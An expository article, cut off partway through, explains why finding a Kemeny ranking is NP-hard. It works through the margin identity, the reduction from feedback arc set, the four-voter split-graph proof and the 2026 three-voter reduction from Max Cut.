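# Why finding the ranking closest to a group's preferences is NP-hard, for voters and for mixtures of preference distributions

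## The ranking with the fewest disagreements, and what it means for it to be hard to find

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same items into one. The rankings might come from voters in an election, or from search engines that list the same web pages in different orders. Probably the most famous rule for this, which John Kemeny published in 1959, is to choose the ranking that disagrees as little as possible, pair by pair, with the input rankings. A computer can quickly count the disagreements for any proposed ranking. Finding the ranking with the fewest is much harder, and nobody has a method that does it quickly for every input.

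The m things to rank are called *alternatives*. A *ranking* orders all m alternatives without ties. Each of n *voters* supplies one ranking, and the list of those n rankings is a *profile*. Voters need not be people. In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) treat search engines as voters, and they note that the web has few voters and many alternatives, the reverse of a usual election. A profile with three or four voters and thousands of alternatives is therefore ordinary.

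The *Kendall tau distance*, which goes back to the statistician Maurice Kendall, is the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings put in opposite order. Write abc for the ranking with a first, b second and c third. Then abc and bca disagree about a and b, disagree about a and c, and agree about b and c, so their distance is 2. With m alternatives, the distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to m(m − 1)/2 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, since they then disagree about every pair. The distance also equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives that turn one ranking into the other. For example, abc becomes bac after one swap and bca after a second.

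Kemeny's rule adds up the distances from a proposed ranking to all n rankings in the profile and selects a ranking with the smallest total, called a *Kemeny ranking*. A profile can have more than one. Some authors minimise the average distance instead, which selects the same rankings because the average is the total divided by n, and n is the same for every proposed ranking.

Dwork and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting this rule. First, if there is one correct order and each voter reports a noisy copy of it, reversing any given pair with some probability below one half, then a Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be that order. Second, the rule is essentially the only one that treats all alternatives alike, behaves consistently when two groups of voters merge, and follows head-to-head majorities in a sense that Young and Levenglick made precise in 1978.

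### Three voters in a circle

Take three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab. Three alternatives allow only six rankings, so the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Proposed ranking | Distance to abc | Distance to bca | Distance to cab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| bca | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| cab | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| acb | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| bac | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| cba | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

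The ranking acb, for instance, differs from abc only on b and c, from cab only on a and c, and from bca on everything, which makes 5. The three voters' own rankings tie at 4, and all three are Kemeny rankings. (On average the distances are 4/3 and 5/3.)

Comparing the alternatives two at a time explains the tie. Two of the three voters put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. These majorities form a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. Although each voter has a coherent order, any ranking of the three alternatives must go against at least one of the majorities. The ranking abc goes against only the majority for c over a, while acb goes against two majorities.

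### Counting only the reversed majorities

The same approach works for every profile. The *majority margin* for a pair of alternatives is the number of voters on the larger side minus the number on the smaller side. The *majority graph* has a point for each alternative and an arrow from a to b wherever more voters put a above b than b above a. The arrow's weight is the margin, and a tied pair has no arrow. A ranking *reverses* the arrow from a to b if it puts b above a.

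Consider one pair, and let p voters put a above b and q voters put b above a, with p at least as large as q. A ranking that puts a above b disagrees with q voters about this pair. A ranking that puts b above a disagrees with p voters, and p is q + (p − q). So the pair costs q in any case, and it costs the margin p − q on top if the ranking reverses the majority. When the pair is tied the margin is zero and the order makes no difference. Adding up over all pairs gives the margin identity:

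**total distance = (sum over all pairs of the smaller side) + (sum of the margins of the arrows that the ranking reverses)**

Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, and Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, both base their proofs on this identity. The sum of the smaller sides depends only on the profile, so minimising the total distance is equivalent to minimising the weight of the reversed arrows.

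In the three-voter example, the smaller side is 1 for each of the three pairs, so every ranking has at least 3 disagreements. Every margin is 1, so each reversed arrow adds one more. The ranking abc reverses one arrow and has 3 + 1 = 4 disagreements, while acb reverses two and has 3 + 2 = 5. The arrows form a cycle, so every ranking must reverse at least one of them. This shows that the minimum is 4 without using the table.

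Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra's *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* gives a slightly larger example, with the rankings abcd, cadb and bcda. The same cycle runs through a, b and c, and each of these three also beats d, a and b by two votes to one and c unanimously. The smaller sides sum to 5, because the unanimous pair contributes nothing. The lowest total a ranking can reach is 6, by putting d last and reversing one arrow of the cycle, as abcd, bcad and cabd do. No voter submitted bcad or cabd. The submitted rankings cadb and bcda have 7 disagreements each, because each reverses an arrow into d as well as one in the cycle.

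The identity also connects Kemeny's rule to an older graph problem. A *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows whose removal leaves a directed graph without cycles. The arrows that a ranking reverses form such a set, because all the other arrows point down the ranking and so cannot form a cycle. Conversely, any feedback arc set gives us a ranking that reverses only arrows in the set. Once the set is removed, some alternative has no arrow entering it, since this is true of every finite graph without cycles. We rank that alternative first, delete it from the graph, and repeat until none are left. The resulting ranking follows every arrow outside the set, so the total weight of the arrows it reverses is at most the weight of the set.

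Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore the same problem as finding a feedback arc set of smallest total weight in the majority graph. In the example, removing the arrow from c to a leaves a → b → c, which gives the ranking abc. Removing the arrow from a to b instead gives bca, and removing the arrow from b to c gives cab.

### One voter, two voters

With one voter there is nothing to compute. The voter's own ranking has distance 0 and every other ranking has a positive distance.

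The case of two voters is almost as simple. When they disagree about a pair, any ranking contradicts exactly one of them, which adds 1 to its total distance. A pair they agree on adds 0 if the ranking follows them and 2 if it doesn't. The smallest possible total is therefore the number of pairs on which the voters disagree, and a ranking achieves it by keeping every comparison they agree on. Each voter's own ranking does this and is therefore a Kemeny ranking, so a computer can return the first ranking it receives. For the voters abc and bca, who agree only that b belongs above c, the Kemeny rankings are abc, bac and bca, each with a total distance of 2. Madarasi states the general rule that, with two voters, the Kemeny rankings are exactly the orders that extend the comparisons the voters share.

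With two voters, the majority graph has an arrow only where both agree. These arrows cannot form a cycle, because each voter's ranking is consistent with all of them. With three voters, a cycle is possible, as in the example with abc, bca and cab.

### A yes-or-no version of the problem

Complexity theorists make "hard to find" precise by replacing the search for a best ranking with a yes-or-no question, called the *decision version*: given a profile and a number d, is there a ranking with total distance at most d? In the three-voter example, the answer is yes when d is 4 and no when d is 3.

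A fast way to answer the decision version would also give a fast way to find a Kemeny ranking. The total distance lies between 0 and n times m(m − 1)/2, so we can find the smallest total by binary search on d. To decide who comes first, we test each alternative x in turn. We count the disagreements with the voters that putting x on top would cause, and add the smallest total for the same profile with x deleted. If the sum equals the smallest total for the full profile, some Kemeny ranking starts with x. We then put x first, delete it from the profile and repeat with the remaining alternatives. For three voters and twenty alternatives, this takes roughly two thousand decision questions, which is manageable if each can be answered quickly.

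A method solves a problem "quickly", or is fast, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as the square or the cube. When a method takes cubic time, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight. When a method tries all rankings, going from ten alternatives to twenty multiplies the number of rankings by about 670 billion. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method.

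*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The decision version of Kemeny's problem is in NP because the evidence for a "yes" is a ranking, and a computer can quickly calculate its total distance and compare it with d. Comparing every pair for every voter takes n times m(m − 1)/2 steps, and Dwork and colleagues mention a faster method that takes time proportional to m log m per voter.

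### Reductions, and a first proof of hardness

Nobody can currently prove that a problem like this one has no fast method, but complexity theorists can compare the difficulty of different problems. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast method for B could then solve A fast too, by translating first, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a new problem is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard *into* the new one, not the other way around.

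A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists familiar examples, including finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other and finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Tens of thousands of such problems reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast methods or none does. Because reductions can be chained, a single reduction from any problem known to be NP-hard is enough to prove another problem NP-hard.

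For Kemeny's rule, the obvious problem to reduce from is feedback arc set, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The decision problem is whether removing at most k arrows from a directed graph can destroy all its cycles. The identity already turns profiles into graphs, but a reduction has to turn an arbitrary graph into a profile. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra do this with a construction that goes back to David McGarvey in 1953 and is short enough to give in full.

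Suppose no two points of the graph have arrows in both directions, and let the points be the alternatives. For every arrow from a to b, we create two voters. One ranks a first and b second, followed by the other alternatives in alphabetical order. The other ranks those other alternatives first, in reverse alphabetical order, followed by a and then b. The two voters both rank a above b but disagree on every other pair, so together they add an arrow from a to b with margin 2 and don't affect the margin of any other pair. The majority graph of the full profile is therefore the original graph with weight 2 on each arrow.

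If the graph has r arrows, there are 2r voters. They split r + 1 to r − 1 on each pair joined by an arrow, and r to r on every other pair. The smaller sides therefore sum to r·m(m − 1)/2 − r. By the margin identity, the graph has a feedback arc set of at most k arrows exactly when some ranking has total distance at most that sum plus 2k. The translation is fast and preserves the answer, so the decision version of Kemeny's problem is NP-complete.

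For the cycle a → b → c → a, the recipe produces six voters, two each with the rankings abc, bca and cab. The fixed part of the total is 3·3 − 3 = 6. Removing one arrow is enough to break the cycle, so the smallest total is 6 + 2 = 8. This is twice the 4 of the original example, as expected, because each ranking now appears twice.

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick first proved in 1989 that Kemeny's problem is NP-hard. Their result places no limit on the number of voters, and in the construction with two voters per arrow, that number grows with the graph. A proof for a small fixed number of voters needs a cleverer translation. Dwork and colleagues found one for four voters in 2001, and Madarasi and Peters each independently found one for three voters in July 2026.

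### What the word "hard" covers

If P and NP were the same class, every NP-complete problem, including Kemeny's, would have a fast method. The question was still open when Fortnow wrote about it on 3 December 2026. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the classes differ. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96 percent, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

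NP-hard does not mean "takes exponential time", although people often use the two as synonyms. Equating them relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially in the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a list of conditions, called clauses, on three variables each. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI published a separate refutation. Such a method is still far slower than a fixed power of n, so P ≠ NP has not been refuted. It may also never be practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the version of OpenAI's algorithm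 that improves on exhaustive search earliest amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, which includes anything that fits in a computer's memory.

The number of possible rankings does not by itself prove that the problem is hard. With m alternatives there are m! rankings (m factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m), which is 3,628,800 for ten alternatives and about 2.4 quintillion for twenty. Peters remarks that with so many possible outputs the NP-hardness is "not surprising", which is fair as an intuition. But the two-voter problem has just as many possible outputs, and the first voter's ranking is always a solution. Sorting twenty names alphabetically also means picking one of 2.4 quintillion arrangements, and a standard method does it in about 70 comparisons. Sorting is easy because if a comes before b and b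 before c, then a must come before c, so there is no need to compare them. That inference fails in a Condorcet cycle.

Dwork and colleagues provide a closer comparison using a different distance, the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each alternative has moved between two rankings. The inputs and the m! possible outputs are the same, yet they give a fast method for finding the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance. Under the footrule, putting an alternative in fifth place adds the same amount to the total wherever the others go, so the task is to assign alternatives to places with the smallest total, a problem with well-known fast solutions. Under the Kendall tau distance, the amount added depends on which four alternatives are above it. Choices about one part of the ranking then affect how much choices elsewhere add, and majority cycles can overlap so that no sequence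 of local decisions settles them all.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as m grows. Unless P = NP, no method can be correct on every profile and always run in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A method can still be fast on most profiles that arise in practice, and any single profile of modest size can still be easy.

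## Four voters: the proof of 2001

As Peters retells it, the 1989 hardness proof by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick combines two facts: feedback arc set is NP-hard, and every directed graph without two-way arrows is the majority graph of some profile. The second fact is McGarvey's theorem, which the recipe with two voters per arrow in the previous section proves. In 1987, Bernard Debord extended the theorem to weighted graphs by showing that some profile produces any given margins, provided that they are all even or all odd. This condition is necessary because, if p voters are on one side of a pair and q on the other, the margin p − q is even exactly when the number of voters, p + q, is even, and that number is the same for every pair.

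Brandt, Harrenstein and colleagues observe in *It Only Takes a Few* (2013) that most hardness results about voting rules that depend on majorities are based on McGarvey's theorem. They name one notable exception, the four-voter proof by Dwork and colleagues.

### What the 1989 theorem leaves open

McGarvey's recipe turns a graph with 300 arrows into a profile with 600 voters. The 1989 theorem therefore rules out a method that is fast for every profile (unless P = NP), but not one that is fast whenever the number of voters is small. For example, a method that takes mⁿ steps for m alternatives and n voters would be impractical for 600 voters, but for four voters it would take m⁴ steps, which counts as fast.

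Restrictions of this kind often make a problem easy. Finding the closest ranking is easy with two voters, as we have seen, and with any fixed number of alternatives, however many voters there are. With five alternatives, for example, a computer can try all 120 rankings. The hardness results therefore don't apply to an ordinary election with a short ballot.

No version of McGarvey's recipe that works for every graph can prove hardness for four voters, because the number of voters it needs grows with the number of alternatives, m. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) lists the attempts to use fewer voters. McGarvey's recipe uses up to m(m − 1). Richard Stearns brought this down to m + 2 in 1959, and Paul Erdős and Leo Moser to a constant times m/log m in 1964. Only the constant can be improved, because Stearns had also shown that some graphs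 need a number of voters proportional to m/log m.

The number of voters needed has to grow because there are so many graphs. With twenty alternatives, there are about 10⁷³ ways to choose four rankings but about 10⁹⁰ directed graphs without two-way arrows, so most of those graphs are not the majority graph of any four voters.

Four voters cannot produce even the triangle a → b → c → a. Each arrow requires at least three of the four votes, since two against two is a tie, so the three arrows require at least nine votes in total. But a ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a cycle, so four voters supply at most eight.

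A cycle with L arrows needs 3L votes, and four voters can supply at most 4(L − 1), which is enough only when L is at least 4. For example, the voters abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc produce the cycle a → b → c → d → a with three votes for each arrow. To get from an arbitrary graph to four voters, we therefore have to lengthen its short cycles first, without changing the answer to the feedback arc set question.

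### Why a few voters mattered

Dwork and colleagues normally dealt with few voters, because their voters were search engines. At least 24 general-purpose engines existed in February 2001, and the experiments in their paper combined seven. They wanted to build a meta-search engine, which sends a query to several engines and merges the resulting lists. They also had similar uses in mind, such as choosing among many restaurants by cuisine, distance and price, where each criterion acts as a voter.

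Kemeny's rule appealed to Dwork and colleagues partly because it protects against spam, meaning pages that an engine ranks undeservedly high. If fewer than half of the engines rank a page too high, a majority still puts better pages above it. Now suppose that for every good page and every bad page, a majority ranks the good one higher. If a ranking puts any bad page above a good one, it must have a bad page directly above a good one somewhere. Swapping those two changes no other comparison and lowers the total distance. A Kemeny ranking therefore lists all the good pages first. Dwork and colleagues call this the extended Condorcet criterion.

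So they had a reason to want exactly this rule for a handful of voters, but the 1989 theorem did not settle whether that was feasible. They proved that even for four voters, no fast exact method exists unless P = NP.

### Splitting every arrow in two

The proof starts from an arbitrary directed graph. Let it have v points and e arrows, and let f be the size of its smallest feedback arc set. For each arrow from a to b we add a new point x in the middle, a *split point*, and replace the arrow by two:

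a → b becomes a → x → b.

The new graph has v + e points and 2e arrows. A cycle with three arrows becomes a cycle with six. The construction also allows two-way arrows, which McGarvey's recipe has to exclude. The arrows a → b and b → a get different split points, so together they become a cycle with four arrows.

The smallest feedback arc set of the split graph still has size f. A split point has only one arrow coming in and one going out, so a cycle that passes through x must use both halves of the arrow a → b. The cycles of the split graph are therefore exactly the cycles of the original graph, with every arrow cut in half.

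Given a feedback arc set of the original graph, we remove the first half of each of its arrows from the split graph. Every cycle in the split graph loses at least one half-arrow, so the removed halves form a feedback arc set of the same size. Conversely, given any feedback arc set of the split graph, we remove each original arrow that has at least one half in the set. Every cycle in the original graph then loses an arrow, and we have removed no more arrows than the set has half-arrows. The smallest feedback arc sets of the two graphs are therefore the same size.

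### How two voters can make many arrows at once

Bachmeier and colleagues give a short explanation of why four voters are enough for a split graph. It starts with two voters, who produce an arrow, with margin 2, exactly where they agree. Suppose a point a has arrows to p, q and r, and there are no other arrows. The rankings apqr and arqp produce this graph, because the voters agree that a is on top and disagree about the order of p, q and r. If all the arrows point towards a instead, a goes at the bottom of both rankings. Bachmeier and colleagues call either kind of graph a *unidirected star*.

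Two voters can also produce several stars at once if no two stars share a point. One voter lists the stars one after another, and the other lists them in reverse order, so they disagree about every pair of alternatives from different stars. If we can sort a graph's arrows into k collections of separate stars, 2k voters can produce the graph, two for each collection. McGarvey's recipe is the extreme case in which each collection is a single arrow.

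In an ordinary graph, we can't pack the arrows into a few collections, because arrows such as a → b and b → c never fit into the same one: b is the head of the first and the tail of the second. In a split graph, two collections are enough, and they need four voters. One collection contains all the arrows from original points to split points. Each split point has only one of these, so the stars around the original points don't overlap. The other contains all the arrows from split points to original points, and again each split point has only one.

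Two voters are not enough. If both rank a above x and x above b, they also both rank a above b, which adds an extra arrow from a to b to the majority graph.

### The four rankings

The construction uses a list of the original points, in any order. For each original point, it also uses a list of its outgoing split points and a separate list of its incoming split points, each in any order.

- **Voter 1** goes through the original points in order and puts each one directly above its outgoing split points.
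- **Voter 2** takes voter 1's blocks in reverse order. Each original point stays at the top of its block, and the split points below it change to the opposite order.
- **Voter 3** goes through the original points in order and puts each one directly below its incoming split points.
- **Voter 4** takes voter 3's blocks in reverse order. Each original point stays at the bottom of its block, and the split points above it change to the opposite order.

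We now check that the majority graph of these rankings is the split graph, with margin 2 on every arrow. Voters 1 and 2 disagree about any two alternatives in different blocks and any two split points in the same block, because voter 2 reversed both the order of the blocks and the order of the split points within each block. They agree only about an original point and one of its outgoing split points. Similarly, voters 3 and 4 agree only about an original point and one of its incoming split points, and both rank the split point higher.

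Let x be the split point on an arrow from a to b. Voters 1 and 2 both put a above x. Voters 3 and 4 have x in the block of b, so they disagree with each other about a and x, and a beats x 3 to 1. Voters 3 and 4 both put x above b, while voters 1 and 2 disagree with each other, so x beats b 3 to 1. On every other pair, voter 1 disagrees with voter 2 and voter 3 disagrees with voter 4, so the vote is 2 to 2. This includes all pairs of original points, even those like a and b that had an arrow between them in the original graph.

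The margin identity now gives us the smallest total distance. Write m for the number of alternatives, v + e. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The 2e pairs with an arrow have one voter on the smaller side, and all the other pairs have two, so the smaller sides add up to

2 · (m(m − 1)/2 − 2e) + 2e = m(m − 1) − 2e.

Each arrow that a ranking reverses adds its margin, which is 2, and every ranking has to reverse at least f arrows. A best ranking reverses exactly f. Therefore

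**smallest total distance = m(m − 1) − 2e + 2f, where m = v + e.**

The original graph has a feedback arc set of at most k arrows exactly when some ranking has a total distance of at most m(m − 1) − 2e + 2k from the four voters. A computer can construct the four rankings in polynomial time, so this reduces feedback arc set to Kemeny's decision problem, which is therefore NP-complete for four voters.

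### The triangle, worked through

For example, no four voters can produce the triangle a → b → c → a directly. Splitting the arrow from a to b with x, the arrow from b to c with y, and the arrow from c to a with z gives the cycle a → x → b → y → c → z → a. The four rankings are axbycz, czbyax, zaxbyc and ycxbza, and the table shows which voters agree with each arrow.

| Arrow | Voter 1: axbycz | Voter 2: czbyax | Voter 3: zaxbyc | Voter 4: ycxbza |
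|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → x | yes | yes | yes | no |
| x → b | yes | no | yes | yes |
| b → y | yes | yes | yes | no |
| y → c | yes | no | yes | yes |
| c → z | yes | yes | no | yes |
| z → a | no | yes | yes | yes |

Every row has three votes for the arrow and one against. The other nine pairs are tied at two votes each. The smaller sides of the 15 pairs add up to 6 · 1 + 9 · 2 = 24. A ranking must reverse at least one arrow of the cycle, which adds 3 − 1 = 2, so the minimum is 26. With m = 6, e = 3 and f = 1, the formula also gives 30 − 6 + 2 = 26.

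Voter 1's ranking, axbycz, reverses only the arrow from z to a. Its distances to the four voters are 0, 12, 5 and 9, for a total of 26. Voter 3's ranking also has a total of 26. The rankings of voters 2 and 4 each reverse two arrows and have a total of 28.

There are six Kemeny rankings here, one for each arrow of the cycle we could reverse. Deleting the split points from them gives abc, bca and cab, each twice, because reversing either half of an original arrow amounts to removing the whole arrow. These same three rankings tied for the three voters abc, bca and cab.

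### Two cycles that share an arrow

In the triangle each block contains just one split point, so it doesn't show why voters 2 and 4 have to reverse the contents of their blocks. Let us add a point d with arrows b → d and d → a. The graph now has two cycles, one through c and one through d, and both use the arrow from a to b. Call the split points of the new arrows u (from b to d) and w (from d to a). The four rankings are:

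- Voter 1: a x b y u c z d w
- Voter 2: d w c z b u y a x
- Voter 3: z w a x b y c u d
- Voter 4: u d y c x b w z a

The point b has two outgoing split points, y and u. Voters 1 and 3 put y above u, and voters 2 and 4 put u above y, so the two tie. If voter 2 had kept y above u, the vote would have been 3 to 1, and the majority graph would have contained an arrow from y to u that corresponds to nothing in the original graph.

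Removing the single arrow from a to b breaks both cycles, so f is 1. There are nine alternatives and five original arrows, so the smallest total distance is 72 − 10 + 2 = 64. The ranking xbyucdzwa achieves it, with distances 9, 24, 19 and 12. Breaking the cycles separately, by removing c → a for one and d → a for the other, corresponds to a ranking with a total of 66. In a large graph with many overlapping cycles, it is hard to find the arrows that break the most cycles at once, and finding the ranking closest to the four voters' rankings involves the same difficulty.

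### What the hard profiles look like

The reduction uses fewer voters but more alternatives. McGarvey's recipe turns a graph with 100 points and 300 arrows into 600 voters who rank 100 alternatives, while splitting turns it into four voters who rank 400. The search-engine problem also has few voters and many alternatives, but these voters' rankings are nothing like those of search engines. Voters 1 and 2 rank the alternatives in almost exactly opposite orders, and so do voters 3 and 4.

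Because of this, nearly every pair is tied and the total distance hardly depends on the ranking. In the example with 400 alternatives, the smaller sides add up to 159,000, and a ranking that reversed all 600 arrows would add only 1,200. So every ranking's total is within 1 percent of the minimum. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but these profiles are no evidence that a nearly minimal total is hard to reach.

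The hardness still matters. The answer to the feedback arc set question depends entirely on the small difference between two totals, and two rankings with almost the same total can order the alternatives very differently. But a user who only wants a low total has no reason to worry about profiles like these.

### The error in the original proof

Dwork and colleagues' proof, which appeared in an online appendix to their paper, contained a mistake. Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng (2009) repaired it in *On the complexity of crossings in permutations*. The "crossings" in the title are another way to picture Kendall tau distance. If we write two rankings side by side as columns and draw a line from each alternative in one column to the same alternative in the other, the lines for two alternatives cross exactly when the rankings disagree about their order.

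Bachmeier and colleagues call the mistake "small" and Peters calls it "minor", but neither describes it. The theorem still holds, because the argument with split points and four rankings is a complete proof.

Biedl and colleagues also used the four-voter result to prove that a related rule is NP-hard to compute for four voters. This rule, which Peters calls Egalitarian Kemeny, minimises the distance to the worst-off voter instead of the total distance. One way to see why the problem is hard is to make four copies of the set of alternatives and let each new voter use all four old rankings, one on each copy. The first new voter uses old rankings 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the copies in order, the second uses 2, 3, 4 and 1, and so on. Every new voter puts the first copy on top, followed by the second, third and fourth.

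Let K be the smallest total distance for the old profile. If we arrange every copy by the same Kemeny ranking, each new voter is at distance exactly K from the result, because each new voter uses each old ranking on exactly one copy. In any arrangement, every copy adds at least K to the sum of the four voters' distances, so the sum is at least 4K and at least one voter is at distance K or more. The smallest possible distance to the worst-off voter is therefore K, and computing it is at least as hard as Kemeny's problem.

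Splitting arrows also works for the question of whether a given alternative comes first in at least one Kemeny ranking. To prove that the answer is yes, one has to give a ranking with that alternative on top and also show that no other ranking has a smaller total. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that the question is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ. This class contains NP, and its problems are those that a computer could solve quickly if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once. Peters points out that, by the same splitting argument, the question stays complete for this class with four voters.

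### Six voters, eight voters and so on

To get from four voters to six, we add one voter with any ranking and another with the exact reverse. The two disagree about every pair, so their votes cancel out in every margin and the majority graph stays the same.

Whichever ranking we propose, the two new voters add 1 to the total distance for each pair, or m(m − 1)/2 in all. For the triangle, adding the voters abcxyz and zyxcba raises the minimum from 26 to 26 + 15 = 41, and the same six rankings achieve it.

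Adding two voters with opposite rankings reduces the problem with n voters to the problem with n + 2, for any n. Since Kemeny's problem is NP-hard for four voters, it is also NP-hard for every larger even number. For example, a fast method for exactly one hundred voters would also solve the four-voter problem, since we could add 48 opposite pairs and run it.

The step never leads from an even number of voters to an odd one, so an odd number needs a different construction. Adding a single voter to the four would shift every margin by 1 and turn every tie into an arrow, and the example with 400 alternatives has more than 79,000 ties.

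## Three voters: a question open for 25 years, settled in 2026

With three voters, or any odd number, no two alternatives can tie, so the majority graph has exactly one arrow between every two alternatives. Such a graph is called a *tournament*, as in a competition where everyone plays everyone else once and no game ends in a draw. The arrows that replace the ties in the four-voter proof form additional cycles, and any ranking must disagree with at least one arrow in each of them.

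Dwork and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that their proof left the case of three voters open, and Biedl and colleagues still called it "wide open" in 2009. Researchers had to find out whether feedback arc set is hard on tournaments at all, and whether a small odd number of voters can produce the hard tournaments.

### Filling in the missing arrows

To turn an arbitrary graph into a tournament, we have to add an arrow between every pair of vertices that lacks one. The added arrows may create so many new cycles that the tournament's smallest feedback arc set is largely unrelated to that of the original graph. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen conjectured in 1992 that finding a smallest feedback arc set is NP-hard even on tournaments. In 2005, Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman found a reduction that relies on random choices, and Alon replaced those choices with a deterministic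 construction in *Ranking tournaments* (2006).

To construct the added arrows, Alon uses a prime p that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. He numbers the points from 0 to p − 1 and draws an arrow from i to j whenever i − j is a nonzero square modulo p. For p = 7, the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4, so point 3 has arrows to 2, 1 and 6. For large p, every ranking follows roughly half of these arrows and reverses the rest. Out of about p²/2 arrows, the number followed and the number reversed differ by at most p^(3/2) · log₂(2p).

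Every ranking therefore disagrees with nearly the same number of added arrows. To make the original arrows outweigh the small differences, Alon replaces every original point with *a* copies of it, so that each original arrow becomes *a*² arrows. If *a* is a high enough power of the number of points, the smallest feedback arc set of the tournament determines that of the original graph. Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo gave a similar proof in *The minimum feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments*, using parity-check matrices in place of squares.

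This makes Kemeny's problem NP-hard for odd numbers of voters, but only if the number of voters can grow. Bachmeier and colleagues note that five voters cannot produce Alon's arithmetic tournament once p is above 603,979,776, and every other fixed odd number of voters also has such a limit.

### Seven voters

*Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2005) gives a more direct reduction, from the problem of assigning true or false to variables to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each variable becomes six blocks of alternatives, three of which form a cycle. A ranking has to reverse one of the majorities in the cycle. Putting one of the three blocks on top makes the variable true, putting another on top makes it false, and putting the third on top never helps. Each clause becomes a single alternative. A ranking disagrees less with the majorities, by a fixed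 amount, if it places that alternative directly below the top block of a variable whose value satisfies the clause.

Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven voters are enough to produce a slight variant of these tournaments. The first voter ranks the blocks of all the variables in order, followed by all the clauses. This gives every pair a margin of 1, but some arrows point the wrong way. Two more voters who agree on certain pairs and disagree on all the others shift the margins of only those pairs by 2, which can reverse a wrong arrow and leave it with margin 1. Three such couples together correct exactly the arrows that the first voter has wrong. A poster by Peters (2016), *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters*, lists the seven rankings.

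Adding pairs of opposite rankings extends the result to nine voters, eleven voters and so on, so only the cases of three and five voters remained open. Conitzer's tournaments did not work for three voters. Peters gives a formula with only four clauses, (x or y or z), (not x or y), (not y or z) and (not z or x), whose tournament no three voters can produce. Three voters can produce every tournament with up to seven alternatives, but not every tournament with eight. A proof for three voters therefore needed a new reduction, with a tournament designed so that three voters could produce it.

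### Max Cut

The reduction that Peters published in July 2026 starts from *Max Cut*. The input is an undirected graph and a number k. The question is whether we can divide the vertices into a left side and a right side so that at least k edges have one end on each side. Such an edge is a *cut edge*. In a triangle, two of the three vertices must be on the same side, so at most two edges are cut edges. In a square, putting opposite corners on the same side makes all four edges cut edges. Karp proved a version with weighted edges NP-complete in 1972, and Michael Garey, David Johnson and Larry Stockmeyer did the same for the unweighted version in 1976.

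To translate this into rankings, Peters needs each vertex to have a group of alternatives with exactly two best orders, one for each side. Complexity theorists call such a group a *gadget*. He also needs something for each edge that makes the total distance smaller when the edge's ends are on different sides.

He assumes that any two vertices joined by an edge have numbers that differ by an even amount of at least 6. We can always arrange this by multiplying every number by 6 and filling the gaps with vertices that have no edges. The triangle, for example, becomes a graph with 18 vertices in which 6, 12 and 18 are joined to each other. The extra vertices don't affect the number of cut edges.

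### Six blocks with exactly two best orders

We first look at a gadget with six single alternatives, A to F, which the three voters rank

**AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF.**

The voters split 2 to 1 on each of the 15 pairs. For instance, the first and third voters rank A above B, and the second ranks B above A. The majority prefers the alphabetically earlier candidate in all but three pairs: D beats A, E beats B, and F beats C.

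The alphabetical order ABCDEF therefore reverses three arrows. The order DAEBFC also reverses three, those from B to D, C to D and C to E. Both orders are at distance 6 from each of the three voters, for a total distance of 18, while each voter's own ranking has a total of 20. We now show that every other order reverses at least four arrows.

The proof uses two collections of three cycles.

| First collection | Second collection |
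|---|---|
| D → A → B → D | D → A → C → D |
| E → B → C → E | E → B → D → E |
| F → C → D → F | F → C → E → F |

Within each collection, no two cycles share an arrow. A ranking has to reverse at least one arrow of every cycle, so it reverses at least three arrows. If it reverses exactly three, they consist of one from each cycle in the first collection, and also of one from each cycle in the second. Each reversed arrow must then appear in both columns of the table. Only six arrows do: D → A, E → B, F → C, B → D, C → D and C → E.

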